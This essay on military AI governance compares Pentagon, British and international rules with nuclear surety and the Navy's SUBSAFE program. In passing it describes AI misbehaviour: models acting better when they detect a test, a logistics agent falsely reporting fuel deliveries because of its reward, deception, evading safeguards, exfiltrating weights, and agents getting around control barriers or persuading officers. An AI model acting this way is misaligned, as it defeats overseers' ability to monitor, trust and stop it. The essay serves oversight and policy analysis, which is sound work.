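Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, unless they are exempt. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is exempt. So is a supervised system, such as the Phalanx gun, that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without human authorization would need approval.

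Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military needs a second approval before fielding it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the first review, the weapon's developers have to show that the design allows for human judgment and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator. The developers must also have a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a design that reduces the risk of losing control of the weapon. By the second review, they must have test results from realistic conditions, including attempted enemy interference. They also need trained operators,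 controls that those operators understand and a final legal review. Later software changes require new tests.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except for the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The department must tell Congress when it changes the directive, but no outside body has to approve a weapon, a waiver or a change.

The directive covers only some uses of general-purpose AI. It excludes cyber tools and unarmed systems, so an agent that breaks into an enemy's network or orders ammunition needs no review under it. A language model that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer really makes the choice. An agent that picked targets for a hundred drones would probably come under the directive, because together they would select and attack targets without a person. Reviewers would then have to consider loss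 of control, but mainly the risk of a weapon attacking the wrong thing. The directive has no test for whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

The directive may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, supports an update but not a complete rewrite, and describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

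The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, would make the review process harder to abandon. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the existing review into law, require ways for people to monitor and stop autonomous weapons, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

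### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office is part of the Pentagon, but its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. A major weapon generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions.

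In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate committee's draft would give it the extra job of checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

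The cuts do not end military testing, because the armed services have their own testers. But those testers work for the organizations that want the weapons, and the central office is the department's closest thing to an independent examiner. The office's legal powers also suit large weapons programs better than chatbots. If the department puts a new commercial model on its networks within 30 days of release, as Hegseth has ordered, the office may have little time to examine it.

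### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, covered much more than weapons. A framework issued with it listed uses of AI that the military and intelligence agencies could not adopt. They could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or discriminate against people
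- infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning readers
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

A few other bans on the list covered matters such as reading people's emotions and deciding their immigration status. Some of the list's bans mainly repeated existing law, while others, such as those on casualty estimates and intelligence reports, added safeguards that no statute clearly required.

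For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards if they interfered with critical work. The agencies therefore oversaw their own compliance, and the president could revoke all of these rules.

None of the banned uses concerned losing control of a general-purpose model. But the memorandum told the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, including acting maliciously on their own and automating the creation of other such models. This gave the institute a small role in judging the models that the security agencies would use.

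Trump's June 2026 memorandum revoked Biden's memorandum and the guidance attached to it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says Trump's memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only.

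The new memorandum is in some ways more direct about loss of control than the old one. Agencies must make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct when necessary. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The memorandum makes research on these properties a priority, and it applies to all AI that the agencies adopt, including general-purpose models and systems they develop themselves.

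The public text leaves the details to later documents. The White House gave agencies until early September to write a governance policy, and until early October for a risk strategy and standard test methods. Some of this work may stay secret, because a separate annex is classified and the test methods need to be published only "where appropriate". The public text also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so it creates no visible duty to record or report a failure.

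The memorandum binds the agencies because it is an order from the president, but nobody can enforce it in court. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that responsibility for AI remains with the military chain of command, not external regulators. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects units from having a supplier switch off their software in battle, but it also means that only the government can stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

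### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the defense law for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, so this one survived the changes of June 2026. But it is only a statement of policy and creates no penalty or inspector. In practice, human control depends on the much older procedures of nuclear surety.

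The statute is also narrower than the ban that Trump revoked. Biden's framework protected human involvement in "informing and executing" the president's decision, while the statute's wording about human action covers only executing it. A president could order retaliation because of a false missile warning from an AI system, and that part of the law would still be satisfied as long as people carried out the order. The June memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

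The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed banning that use as well in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

China has accepted a similar principle. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it is not a treaty. It does not define human control or let either country check the other's systems, and it leaves out AI that warns of an attack or advises on how to respond.

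### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, came out in November 2024 and covers AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons. It therefore applies to a language model that suggests targets, even though a person makes the final choice.

Teams must assess a system's ethical and safety risks before they build or buy it, and keep doing so until they retire it. They must show who is responsible for the system, how well its users understand it and how reliable it is. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level.

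The ministry's policy suits general-purpose models better than Directive 3000.09 does, because it would cover a logistics agent or a chatbot for intelligence analysts. It treats loss of control mainly as a matter of reliability and human oversight, and includes no specific tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. The policy is mandatory for the ministry's staff but is not an act of Parliament. The ministry wrote it, supervises compliance and can revise it.

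### International commitments

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree to test military AI, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications. They also agree to build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior. These commitments apply to general-purpose models used by a military as well as to weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no one inspects the countries that endorse it. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left out that provision.

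Support has weakened for the documents issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Around 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, though China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

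Of these efforts, only the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are aimed at possible binding rules, and they have put none into force in 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Any new protocol would take effect only six months after 20 countries had ratified it, and would bind only the countries that ratified it.

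Even a successful protocol would leave out most of the AI described in this section, because the group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. An agent that controls a military's supplies or computer networks but never fires a weapon would fall outside that mandate.

| Rule | General-purpose models and loss of control | Binding? | Who checks | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
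| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Only as part of a weapon | On the department | Its own senior officials | Deputy secretary can waive most of the review; the department can rewrite it |
| 2024 memorandum | Partly, through voluntary tests | No longer; revoked in June 2026 | Agencies checked themselves | Agency AI officers could waive some safeguards |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes, but in general terms | On agencies | Agencies and the White House | The president |
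| US statute on nuclear weapons | Any AI that affects nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy | No special inspector | Congress |
| JSP 936 | Yes, but without specific tests for loss of control | On the British ministry | The ministry | The ministry |
| Political declaration | Yes, in general terms | No | Nobody | Each country |
| REAIM principles | Military AI in general | No | Nobody | Each country |
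| UN talks | Autonomous weapons only | No protocol in force | Nobody yet | Depends on any future protocol |
| US-China statement | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Nobody | Either country |

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed requiring the largest AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon about dangerous behavior in their models. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue the regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

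Suppliers would have to report security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it was material. They would also have to disclose who can access the weights and whether their models had evaded safeguards or taken autonomous actions that nobody prompted. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

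When misbehavior has caused no harm, the state laws require a report only in narrow cases of deception. The bill would fill this gap by requiring suppliers to tell the Pentagon about any such misbehavior that was material. Secrecy would also be less of an obstacle to reporting, because the Pentagon can receive classified details.

Gillibrand's earlier bill, from June, is more specific about what "worrying behavior" might mean. It lists deception, unauthorized autonomous action, evasion of safeguards and automated research toward more powerful AI. If a model tried to copy its weights out of a company's systems, the company would have 72 hours to report it. These behaviors are some of the main warning signs of takeover risk, and Directive 3000.09 mentions none of them.

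The October bill would bind companies, but the Pentagon would write the regulations, receive the reports and decide what to do about them. The Pentagon could keep using a model after a worrying report if it thought the military advantage was worth the risk. A small contractor that retrained an open-weight model would probably fall below the $100 million threshold, and a model the government trained itself would have no supplier to report on it.

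Suppliers also cannot report incidents they cannot see on a classified network. Gillibrand's June bill deals with this better, because it would make the department notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a supplier's report or discovering an incident itself. The bill would also require approval from a very senior official before the military used AI in high-consequence work such as targeting, cyber operations or critical logistics. Those provisions would cover much of the general-purpose AI that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

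Like the FRONTIER Act, the October bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, alone or as part of the annual defense bill. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

A House proposal on the same subject was much weaker. In June, the Texas Republican Ronny Jackson offered an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that would have had the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and guarding against spies. It would not have required companies to follow the advice or to report how their models behaved.

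## Whether military safety culture can stand in for outside regulation

Military rules for AI are too new to show whether armed forces can regulate a dangerous technology by themselves. Nuclear weapons provide a much longer record. The United States has kept them since 1945 without an accidental nuclear explosion, using a system of design rules, procedures and inspections called nuclear surety. The US Navy has also almost stopped losing submarines to accidents. If military discipline alone explains these successes, outside regulation of military AI may matter less than its supporters think.

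### How nuclear surety works

A nuclear weapon has to explode whenever the president orders it and never at any other time. The two halves of this "always/never" requirement conflict because every lock that prevents an accident is one more part that could fail in a war.

Crews prevented accidental nuclear explosions in early bombs by keeping the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserting it shortly before use. From the late 1950s, the military wanted weapons it could use at short notice, so the laboratories sealed the nuclear material inside. Safety then depended on wiring and switches. Engineers assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. According to Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit could spread the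 damage unpredictably instead of disabling the bomb.

In March 1968, less than two months after a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, Carl Walske set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. He limited the chance of an explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and to one in a million in an accident. The limits apply to explosions with a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*).

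Nobody could prove by testing that a single part fails less than once in a million accidents. That would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves need. Engineers instead put two devices in series, each with no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third device, which designers do not count on in an accident, brings the risk in normal conditions down to one in a billion. Multiplying the devices' failure rates gives the correct risk only if the devices fail independently. If a single fault defeated both accident devices once in 10,000 accidents, the real risk would be about 100 times the limit. Designers therefore try to use two different kinds of mechanism.

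### A bomb in a burning aircraft

Suppose a bomber catches fire on a runway with a modern bomb on board. The flames burn the insulation off the aircraft's cables, and 28-volt power leaks into the wires leading to the bomb. In many 1950s weapons, the same voltage drove the safety switch's motor, so stray current might have turned the switch.

In the modern bomb, a barrier surrounds the parts that a nuclear explosion requires, and firing energy can enter only through two strong links. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses. The pattern often has 24 steps with two possibilities at each, which makes about 17 million patterns, and most strong links lock up after one wrong attempt. The stray current does not carry the right pattern, so neither strong link lets it through.

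If the fire keeps burning, it will eventually damage the strong links, and they may stop blocking the current. By then, a weak link should have failed. This is a part the bomb needs in order to explode, and designers build it to fail early. Often it is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, made from materials with a fairly low melting point. Wolfgang compares this to an ice cream bar melting before a steel lock. Once the capacitor melts, the bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion, even if current gets past both strong links.

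Which part fails first depends on where the parts sit. In the first generation of these devices, from the 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a hot spot could have ruined a strong link before the capacitor failed. One later design reduced the problem by using a small explosive pellet as both the weak link and the moving part of the strong link.

The great advantage of this approach is that engineers don't have to predict every accident. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls it "assured safety" and bases it on properties such as melting points and electrical conductivity. Donnell also explains that testing could not replace it, because tests that destroy weapons are very expensive and no number of them could cover every possible accident.

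Besides strong links, which guard against accidents, the United States uses permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right codes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, two people must enter separate codes at the same time, so nobody can arm the weapon alone. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon during handling and maintenance either. Inspectors from the armed services and the Pentagon regularly check whether units follow these procedures, and a unit that fails can lose its certification for nuclear work.

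### The accident record

The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Several came so close to disaster that they led to changes in weapon design.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, just as it would have over a target. In a 1969 memo made public in 2013, a Sandia supervisor concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Engineers learned from Goldsboro that a bomb will respond to an accidental drop as it would to a deliberate one unless it also requires a signal that only a person would send.

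In 1966, another B-52 collided with a refueling plane over Palomares, Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The crash near Thule in January 1968 contaminated the sea ice. The next day, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air.

The record is weaker evidence for the one-in-a-million limit than it may seem. Even if each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance of none. Several of the accidents also involved early bombs that could not have produced a nuclear explosion because they lacked their nuclear capsules. The case for the limit therefore depends mainly on the engineering.

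Surety also depends on the people and computers around the weapons, and those have failed repeatedly. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Each time, officers checked other sensors and found no attack.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, believing that the missiles carried dummy warheads. The bomber stayed on the ground overnight and then flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realized that the warheads were missing. Several crews had skipped checks that would have caught the error. The weapons' safety devices still worked, but they could not prevent crews from losing track of the weapons. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers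 in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, so good scores were not reliable evidence that officers knew their jobs.

### Was it discipline or luck?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear record to compare two theories. High-reliability theorists had studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They credited backup systems, constant training, a willingness to learn from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because small failures combine in ways nobody expects and spread too quickly for anyone to step in.

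Sagan had expected the nuclear record to support the high-reliability theorists but found more support for Perrow. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and sounded the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

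Sagan also argued that backup systems can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule was monitoring a missile-warning radar there so that, if the base lost contact, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. But if the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the United States would have lost contact with the base and detected a nuclear blast, much as it would have in a real attack.

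Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability researcher, replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had described how a few unusual organizations worked and never promised that good management could prevent every accident. A defender of the military can also point out that the backups worked at Volk Field, since an officer stopped the planes. Sagan would call that luck, because the officer's use of his headlights was not part of any procedure.

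La Porte's reply successfully defends the research but does little to support the argument that a military can do without outside checks. If only a few unusual organizations are highly reliable, someone has to find out whether a particular military AI program is one of them. The program's own leaders are badly placed to judge, because both theories predict a long period without disaster.

### Who made nuclear weapons safer?

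Much of the pressure for safety came from outside the armed services. Nuclear weapons were fitted with locks, called permissive action links, in large part because members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960 and saw allied planes carrying American nuclear bombs with very few American guards. Scientists at the civilian laboratories developed the locks, and President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962.

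The nuclear weapons laboratories belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. According to Plummer and Greenwood, this was mainly to put safety on an equal footing with performance in war. At Sandia, the safety reviewers had their own managers and funding, separate from the designers'. They listed every departure from the safety principles rather than simply passing or failing a weapon. Donnell writes that the designers alone had to prove a weapon safe, while everyone else challenged them aggressively.

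Stevens (2001) notes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that many of Sandia's civilian engineers spent their whole careers on nuclear weapons, while officers and political appointees changed jobs often. A congressional committee kept research funding fairly steady for decades.

Even so, warnings took a long time to have an effect. In fall 1974, Sandia formally questioned the safety of bombs and missiles carried by aircraft on alert, in a letter from its vice president Glenn Fowler, and its engineers kept pressing for changes. In 1980, an alert bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned for hours at a base in North Dakota while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A, one of the missiles that worried the engineers, off alert bombers in 1990, after the danger had become public and the House Armed Services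 Committee had set up a panel of outside physicists to examine nuclear weapon safety. In 1998, 30 years after Walske's letter, the oldest weapons still had no modern strong links.

The 1968 limits came from a committee that included officers, so the military was not simply an obstacle. But no military commander could design a nuclear weapon and approve its safety without the civilian laboratories, which makes nuclear surety a poor example of a military regulating itself. The Pentagon's AI programs have no comparable civilian partner with its own funding, full access and a duty to object.

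### SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is a better example of self-regulation because the Navy runs it internally. It began after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

The Navy has a likely explanation for why Thresher sank, though nobody knows for certain. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, provided the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. One or more probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks, so the crew could not surface.

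The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), his testimony to Congress, describes a program with only two aims, to keep water out and to let a submarine recover if water gets in. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that affect those aims, and the Navy needs "objective quality evidence" for each one, such as a signed weld record or a pressure test. Without that evidence, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. Anyone who opens up a certified part must document the repair and restore the part to its certified condition.

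Three separate offices share power over each submarine. A program manager handles cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and a safety office audits the work. The program manager cannot save time by waiving a requirement. Rear Admiral Duryea explains the need for checks in a slide in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*: "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice".

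| | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1963 | 16 | One every three years |
| Since SUBSAFE began in 1963 | 1, not SUBSAFE-certified | One in 63 years |

The exact count depends on what qualifies as a loss, as Cox (2018) explains in *H-019-3*. The comparison also overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines to accidents. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. The improvement is therefore still large, though better boats and training probably account for some of it.

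The only U.S. submarine lost since 1963 was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Admiral Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented. He may have been too confident, because the U.S. Naval Institute reports that a court of inquiry could not determine why Scorpion sank.

SUBSAFE's standards have also slipped. In the mid-1980s, after a series of incidents, a review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had started to treat requirements as goals. The Navy responded by strengthening its independent safety office and audits. It also trains staff every year with a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. This is good evidence that a military can notice and correct its own decline without a civilian regulator.

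Submarines are an unusually favorable case, though. A sunken submarine is impossible to overlook, and the people who run the program share the danger, since designers and senior managers often go on sea trials. Congress was also watching. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held its own investigation of Thresher, partly in secret, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*

### Which practices carry over to AI?

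Researchers often look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and finds that domestic safety regulation is one of their four main subjects.

The most hopeful argument for relying on military safety culture comes from research on high-reliability organizations. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), organizations can sometimes stay safe with equipment they know is unreliable if they actively manage its weaknesses. This matters for AI because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends involving critics and "pathological thinkers" who focus on the worst that could happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns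 similar principles into requirements for documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of checks.

Some practices from surety and SUBSAFE would suit a military logistics agent that can order fuel and redirect trucks, but others would not.

| Practice | Equivalent for the agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two officers approve any unusually large order | Well, if they have time to examine it |
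| Objective quality evidence | Signed records of the model version, permissions and test results | Well |
| Recertification after repairs | New tests after every model update | Well in principle, but frequent updates make it expensive |
| Separate safety authority | An office that can block the agent whatever the mission's schedule | Well, if the office keeps its staff and powers |
| Strong link | A barrier between the agent and systems it should not control | Partly |
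| Weak link | Hardware that cuts the agent's power or access if monitoring fails | Partly; nothing similar exists inside the model |
| One-in-a-million limit | A maximum rate of dangerous behavior | Poorly |

Strong links carry over only partly to AI because a capable agent with the wrong goals might search for a way around them, which a fire does not do. Lightning or a short circuit will almost never happen to produce the pattern that unlocks a strong link, but an agent could find a password on the network or persuade an officer to enter it. Permissive action links are a closer model because engineers designed them to resist people. Even the two-person rule, though, assumes that two people will rarely make the same bad choice together. Two copies of one AI model may well do so, so using one to check the other would add less safety than a second independent device does.

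Testing the agent against the numerical limit is easier than testing bombs, because testing software is cheap. If the military ran the agent through three million simulated days and it never misbehaved, standard statistics would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence. But that conclusion holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. An AI model may recognize a test and behave better, whereas a capacitor melts at the same temperature in both settings. The missile officers who cheated posed a similar problem for the Air Force, but their superiors knew the correct answers, which people testing an AI agent may not.

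Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five fields, including nuclear power and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with requirements that a system must meet in specified conditions. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, relies heavily on such requirements and does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want a similar combination for AI, but find that strong guarantees are not possible for current models because their inner workings come from training, not from engineers' specifications. They call for research into verifiable AI designs.

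Failure is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons or submarines. An accidental nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT is a clear failure, and so is a flooded submarine. If an AI logistics agent sends fuel to the wrong base, that might be an ordinary mistake, a misunderstood order or the first sign that the agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

A safety case could make the definition more precise. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies have borrowed the term for vague claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or stating an acceptable level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also finds significant weaknesses in how AI researchers use safety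 cases, but tries to fix the method. It works through a safety case about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

For the logistics agent, the most promising approach may be to copy SUBSAFE's narrow boundary. The military could certify the ordinary software and hardware that limit the agent's spending, record its actions and switch it off. Engineers can inspect those parts even if they cannot fully understand the model. This would work better for an agent that orders fuel than for one with strong hacking skills, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

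Certification takes time, and military AI changes much faster than submarines or warheads. A nuclear weapon may stay in service for 30 years or more, so even a long review is short compared with its years of use. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models might not leave time to fully review each one before the next arrives. The Pentagon could use older, certified models for its most dangerous work and the newest ones for low-risk tasks such as drafting memos, but its AI strategy treats delay as the greater risk.

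The history also gives little reason to expect such restraint before a disaster. The Navy created SUBSAFE after 129 people died, and Walske set the nuclear limits after two crashes scattered radioactive material abroad. Both times the military could recover and change its methods, which it might not be able to do after an AI takeover.

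## How classification affects learning from AI failures

The US military learned from its submarine and nuclear weapon accidents partly because nobody could overlook a lost submarine or a crashed bomber. An AI agent's failure on a classified network is easier to miss. Classification hides such a failure from enemies, but also from many of the people who could help fix it.

### Six steps from a failure to a safer system

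Suppose a military logistics agent reports fuel deliveries that never happened, because its training rewarded it for completed orders. To learn from this, someone has to notice a false report, record it and share it with the people who build and use the model. They then have to compare it with other cases, fix the cause and check that the fix works.

| Step | Effect of classification |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Fewer people use or test the system, but trained staff can still spot a fault |
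| Recording | Little; a classified network can log everything the agent does |
| Sharing | Large; the developer and other users learn only what the military tells them |
| Comparing | Large; similar failures may sit in separate files that no one person can read |
| Fixing | Indirect; engineers may have to repair a fault without seeing the full evidence |
| Checking the fix | Large; outsiders cannot repeat the tests |

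A supervisor who finds one false delivery might blame a clerical error. A retailer using the same model might find false deliveries in its own warehouse and also blame clerical error. Someone who saw both cases would be more likely to suspect the model.

Military AI programs outside civilian regulation can learn from published accounts of civilian failures, such as a retailer's, but classification makes it much harder for civilian companies to learn from military ones. Civilian accounts help the military less when a fault arises only in a military version of the model, or only when the model has military tools.

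With Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic can't see, learning can stop after the second step unless the Pentagon passes on what it finds.

Organizations also fail to learn for reasons other than secrecy. Officers may hide mistakes to protect their careers, and managers may know about a fault for years without paying to repair it. Two older failures, at a Soviet nuclear plant and in an American air defense system, help distinguish these causes.

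### The Leningrad accident and Chernobyl

Early on November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant were taking one of a reactor's two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong turbine. The reactor shut down automatically. The shift's leaders wanted to restart it quickly, but xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was suppressing the nuclear reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core.

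In the 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear power plant, only one region of the reactor core restarted properly. The operators raised its power too fast, and a fuel channel burst. They stopped the reactor, but nearly 100 fuel assemblies were leaking and had to be removed. The plant released radioactive material without warning nearby residents, according to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), a history based mostly on memoirs.

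The reactor was the first RBMK, a type the Soviet Union also built at Chernobyl. In this design, cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons remain, so power can rise and boil still more water. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, which was too slow to stop a sudden surge. In 1976, after the accident, a government commission recommended work on a faster emergency system. The designers did not install one until after the Chernobyl disaster ten years later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

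The ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program also ran the Leningrad plant, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident internally and did not let the energy ministry's staff see the file. Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl who was training at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to read the shift log. The staff refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share such information with energy ministry employees.

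The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had burst the fuel channel. A Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found this unconvincing. It concluded that the people running other RBMK plants never learned the real causes. The original investigators' findings remain unpublished, according to Yusov and colleagues.

Chernobyl's staff did receive one lesson from the accident, but not the reason for it. New rules required operators to shut down an RBMK if the control rods still in the core provided less absorption than 15 fully inserted rods. In Nuclear Engineering International, the Chernobyl engineer Anatoly Dyatlov recalled that staff there and at other plants thought this limit was meant to help them spread power evenly across the core.

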